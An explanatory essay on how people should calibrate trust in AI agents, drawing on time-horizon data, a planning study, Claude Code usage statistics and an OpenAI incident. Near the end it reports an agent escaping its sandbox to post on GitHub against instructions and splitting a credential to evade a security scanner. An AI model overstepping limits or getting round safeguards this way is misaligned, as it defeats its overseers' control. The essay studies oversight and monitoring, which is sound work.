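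### Small error rates in long tasks

Suppose closing one shop's accounts takes 50 steps, and the agent gets each step right with probability 0.98. The probability that it gets all of them right is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

After watching a few steps, the bookkeeper would think the agent was nearly perfect, but it would fail at almost two shops out of three. To succeed at 90 percent of shops, it would need to get each step right about 99.8 percent of the time.

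This calculation assumes that every step has to succeed, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. If the agent corrected half its errors, its success rate would rise to about 60 percent. Errors may also cluster. An agent that misreads one shop's date format might get 30 steps wrong at that shop and none at the next, so the same number of errors would spoil fewer accounts.

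*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a similar model, in which an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a human one hour, it has a 25 percent chance of completing one that takes two hours.

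Ord was explaining data from METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, and the agent is usually several times faster.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates. Its 50 percent horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Its 80 percent horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports. A person who needs the agent to succeed four times out of five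 should therefore give it much shorter tasks than someone who can accept success half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a similar gap in earlier models, whose 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons.

Even an 80 percent success rate is too low for much real work. According to a METR (2026) note on the limitations of METR's original study, written by one of the study's main authors, a time horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98 percent of the time.

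For Mythos Preview, the length of task that meets this standard depends on the curve used. If its 50 percent horizon is exactly 16 hours, Ord's constant-risk model gives 98 percent success on tasks of about 28 minutes. METR's type of curve, drawn through both published horizons, gives about ten minutes. Neither figure was measured, and according to METR's note, finding a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them.

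The horizons also come mainly from self-contained software tasks with clear criteria for success. When METR applied its method to tasks in which agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent that clicks through a bank's website may be much less reliable than one that reads the same payments from a file.

### Where in a long task to check

If the risk of failure fell as a task went on, the bookkeeper could watch the first few steps closely and then relax. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord concluded in 2026 that agents' failure rates probably do fall this way. But Zhao shows that a horizon curve can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

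Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 0.9 and each hour of a hard task with probability 0.4. On average, it succeeds at 65 percent of one-hour tasks and 48.5 percent of two-hour tasks. The risk of failure seems to fall from 35 percent in the first hour to 25 percent in the second (because 48.5/65 is about 75 percent), although it is constant within every task. It seems to fall because most of the hard tasks fail in the first hour, so most of the tasks that remain are easy.

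Running the same task several times gives more information. Zhao's analysis of METR's older data suggests that for five leading models the risk may have risen during a task. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also says that the finding rests on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and that it could arise because some tasks' difficulty doesn't match their length. For now, the horizon data give the bookkeeper no good reason to check early rather than late.

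People can learn from repeated runs which tasks to delegate, because many of an agent's failures are consistent. Of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A bookkeeper who does the same work for ten shops every month may learn that the agent can handle nine of them but not the tenth.

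### What fifty clean runs prove

After five months the agent has closed 50 sets of accounts, and the bookkeeper has found no errors. As with the pharmacist's ten successful trials, this doesn't rule out a sizable failure rate. An agent that fails 5.8 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of 50 clean runs, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 6 percent. To lower the bound to 1 percent, she would need 299 clean runs, close to METR's figure of 300 tasks.

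The bound depends on several assumptions:

- Future tasks resemble the earlier ones. Fifty shops with invoices in dollars say little about one that also sells in euros.
- The runs are independent. Five months of work for the same ten shops may be closer to ten tests than to 50.
- The agent stays the same. After a change of model, the old record counts only to the extent that the new model behaves like the old one.
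- She would have noticed a failure. If she notices only half of them, the upper bound doubles to about 12 percent.

A clean record on short tasks is especially weak evidence about long ones. Suppose the 50 tasks would each have taken a human ten minutes, and she now wants to delegate one that would take five hours. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, the new task is as risky as 30 of the old ones in a row. Fifty clean runs don't rule out a failure rate of 5.8 percent on each short task, and at that rate the agent would succeed at the long one only 17 percent of the time. It may well be much more reliable than that.

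The failure rate she can accept also depends on what the agent is permitted to do. A rate of 6 percent may be fine for drafts she reads before sending, but not for payments.

### Judging an agent by its plan

An agent can write out a plan before it acts, so that the user can check the plan first. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether involving people in planning and execution improves their trust and results. They had 248 people use an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker language model than those available in 2026, for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both or do neither.

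After seeing the plan, people answered whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. For the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor correct the actions, the published scores imply these results:

| Task | Trusted the plan | Result was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | 89% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card bill | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a TV repair | 90% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | 94% | 95% |
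| Booking flights | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 81% | 6% |

People's trust hardly varied between tasks, even though the agent almost always succeeded at some and almost never at others. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had very little resolution. Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have done about as well.

He and colleagues compared trust with the quality of the plan instead of the result. They counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a plan that experts had given the highest rating or distrusted a plan with any lower rating. Calibrated trust averaged about 50 percent in every group, but only 3 to 27 percent for the three flawed plans. This measure counts trust in the plan for the credit card bill as miscalibrated, even though that plan usually worked despite its flaw. It also counts trust in the plan for the trip as calibrated because the plan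 was fine, even though the agent chose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out.

Taking part in the agent's work did not make people's trust better calibrated on average, and its effect on results was mixed. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent left one out. People who could edit the plan sometimes fixed this, and the success rate rose from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. But people also made good plans worse, and in the alarm task, success fell from 95 percent to 75 percent among those who could edit the plan but not the actions.

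Approving each action helped most with the trip to Japan, where it raised success from 6 to 23 percent. Even so, most people let the wrong itinerary through. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

Each participant had one session, and a correct result earned a bonus of only five pence. They might have read more carefully with their own money at stake. Newer agents should also make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo did, though their flawed plans may look as good as their sound ones.

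### How users change over hundreds of sessions

The best evidence in these sources on behavior over a longer period is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzes the company's own records of how people use Claude Code, a programming agent. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can switch on full auto-approve, which lets the agent work without asking. They can also interrupt it at any time.

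People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions became more common too. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. (A turn is a stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also describes the gradual rise in auto-approval as a steady accumulation of trust. That is harder to tell from the data, because the average could also rise gradually if each user switched abruptly, as the threshold effect would predict, but at different times.

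Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic mentions some of them. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more help. Some may have wanted auto-approve from the start and only later found the setting. Also, people who gave up on the agent never reach 750 sessions, so those who do may have been more trusting, or more skilled at supervising it, all along.

The rise in interruptions could even occur without anyone becoming more watchful, just because people use auto-approve more often. Suppose people always interrupt 21 percent of turns when auto-approve is on and 1 percent when it is off, and turns are spread evenly over sessions. With auto-approve in 20 percent of sessions, they interrupt 5 percent of all turns. With auto-approve in 40 percent, they interrupt 9 percent. The 21 and 1 percent rates are invented, but they reproduce Anthropic's figures exactly.

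Anthropic thinks that people generally give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. Only one agent turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, while METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours half the time. Anthropic says the two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures how long the agent runs and the other how long a human would take. A more serious objection is that few people want to leave an agent alone with a task it will fail half the time, so short turns may be sensible.

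### Complacency or better-aimed monitoring?

Fewer approvals could mean that experienced users have become complacent, and more interruptions could mean that they have learned where to look. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know when the agent was going wrong.

Suppose two programmers each supervise 1,000 turns, and the agent goes wrong in 100 of them:

| | Interrupts when the agent is wrong | Interrupts when it is right | All interruptions |
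|---|---|---|---|
| Well-aimed monitoring | 60 of 100 | 30 of 900 | 90 |
| Random interruptions | 9 of 100 | 81 of 900 | 90 |

Suppose two programmers each interrupt an AI agent on 9 percent of turns, the rate Anthropic found among experienced users. One catches most of the agent's errors, while the other catches no more than they would by interrupting at random. Anthropic's report has no measure of the errors users missed, so it can't show which programmer its users resemble.

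Users' reasons for interrupting the agent give limited evidence of whether they were following its work. In a sample of 500,000, about 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that people were following the work. Another 17 percent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because users already had the help they needed. Claude itself classified these reasons, and privacy restrictions prevented people from inspecting the underlying conversations.

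Researchers could get better data from the turns that nobody interrupted. Experts could review a random sample of them for errors, or researchers could trace later bug fixes to the turn that introduced the bug. To study rare but serious errors, they could plant harmless errors and record how many users notice them and how quickly. They would also need to compare tasks of similar difficulty. A change of model offers a natural test, because users who monitor well, unlike complacent ones, should watch more closely for a while afterward.

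Requiring approval for every action doesn't guarantee oversight either. A programmer who has to approve 200 actions a day may stop reading them. Anthropic raises a similar concern in arguing against rules that would require approval of each action, which it expects to cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic sells the agent, and its data don't compare the errors that get through with and without approval of each action.

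Programming is also an unusually favorable case, as Anthropic acknowledges, because people can run the code and see if it works. The bookkeeper might not learn of a wrong entry until an audit. If she switched on auto-approve after a few good months, like the programmers, she would have far fewer chances to learn that she had done so too soon.

### Reliance withdrawn and restored

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how the company had stopped relying on one of its own agents and then started again under new conditions. The agent was an internal model for very long tasks. Staff had limited access to it, and OpenAI monitored its use.

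In one case, OpenAI asked the agent to improve the training of a small language model and told it to post the results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The public benchmark came with instructions to post results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The agent worked for about an hour until it found a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner detected an access credential and blocked the agent. The agent split the credential in two so that the scanner wouldn't recognize it, and reassembled it later.

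OpenAI paused access to the model. It reports that its earlier models would have stopped at such barriers and returned to the user. The new model's persistence made it useful for difficult problems, but it also made its predecessors' good record a poor guide to what it would do in the same sandbox. The bookkeeper faces the same problem on a smaller scale when a model is updated.

The second case also shows why checking actions one by one may not be enough. Splitting a piece of text in two is harmless in itself, and its purpose becomes clear only from the sequence of actions, so someone approving each step could easily have allowed it.

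Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the agent and alert the user. It also made the agent's actions easier for users to inspect. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the agent had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the agent had permission to stop if it had not timed out.

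OpenAI's renewed reliance was a form of contingent trust. The company let people use the agent again only if access stayed limited, the monitor was running and users could stop the work. It also had a more specific view than before of what could go wrong. Trust ratings from before and after the episode would have shown a fall and a partial recovery, but none of these conditions.

It is less clear what OpenAI trusts, because it relies on the agent and its safeguards together. Similarly, if the bookkeeper lets a new assistant handle cash only while a camera is on, she may be relying on the camera more than on the assistant. OpenAI both retrained the agent and added the monitor, and its account doesn't show how much each contributed.

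OpenAI wrote on July 20, 2026, that it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. It did not say how many sessions there were, so nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound like the one for 50 clean runs. The record also depends on whether the monitor and staff notice problems, and on what OpenAI counts as serious.

Users must also decide how much to rely on the monitor. They can tell the agent to continue if they think an alert is false, and OpenAI has been adjusting the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. If most alerts are still false, users may learn to dismiss them, as operators do with other alarms.

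### What the process view recommends

Hoffman and colleagues' ideas about trusting, including active exploration, carry over to agents fairly directly. In the bookkeeper's case, they might lead to the following advice:

| Advice | What the bookkeeper would do | Evidence from the studies above |
|---|---|---|
| Extend trust by function | Let the agent read accounts first, then draft emails, then send them | Claude Code users do allow more over time, but Anthropic didn't test whether this gives better results |
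| Check where errors are visible and hard to undo | Approve the emails instead of the whole plan | Partly tested: approving actions clearly improved one of six tasks in He and colleagues' experiment, without improving calibration |
| Watch the sequence of actions | Set an alert for when the agent opens last year's invoices | OpenAI's small replay, with no published counts |
| Probe the agent's limits | Have it close a copy of old accounts with planted errors | Not tested |
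| Probe again after a model update | Repeat the same exercise before the next real month-end | Not tested |

The first piece of advice is less cautious than it looks if each new permission depends only on a run of successes. The bookkeeper might let the agent send emails after 50 good drafts, but drafting an email and deciding whether a customer should receive it are different skills. She would do better to ask what each new permission lets the agent do that its earlier work did not test.

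Probing with old accounts would solve one of her main problems. She already knows the right answers for a month she has closed, so she would notice nearly every failure, including those that a tidy summary would hide. She can also choose difficult cases, such as a customer who paid two invoices at once. Some participants in He and colleagues' experiment wanted to work in a similar way. One suggested planning, testing, observing the result and then going back to the plan. He and colleagues propose that an agent could first simulate the whole task for the user to inspect.

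A rehearsal also has limits. If the copy of the accounts has no working email, the bookkeeper can't see what the agent does when a message bounces or a customer replies. The agent may also behave differently when it meets a barrier that the rehearsal didn't include, as OpenAI's agent did when it got out of the sandbox. The bookkeeper would still need a way to stop the agent during the real month-end, and some reason to be watching when the agent needs stopping.
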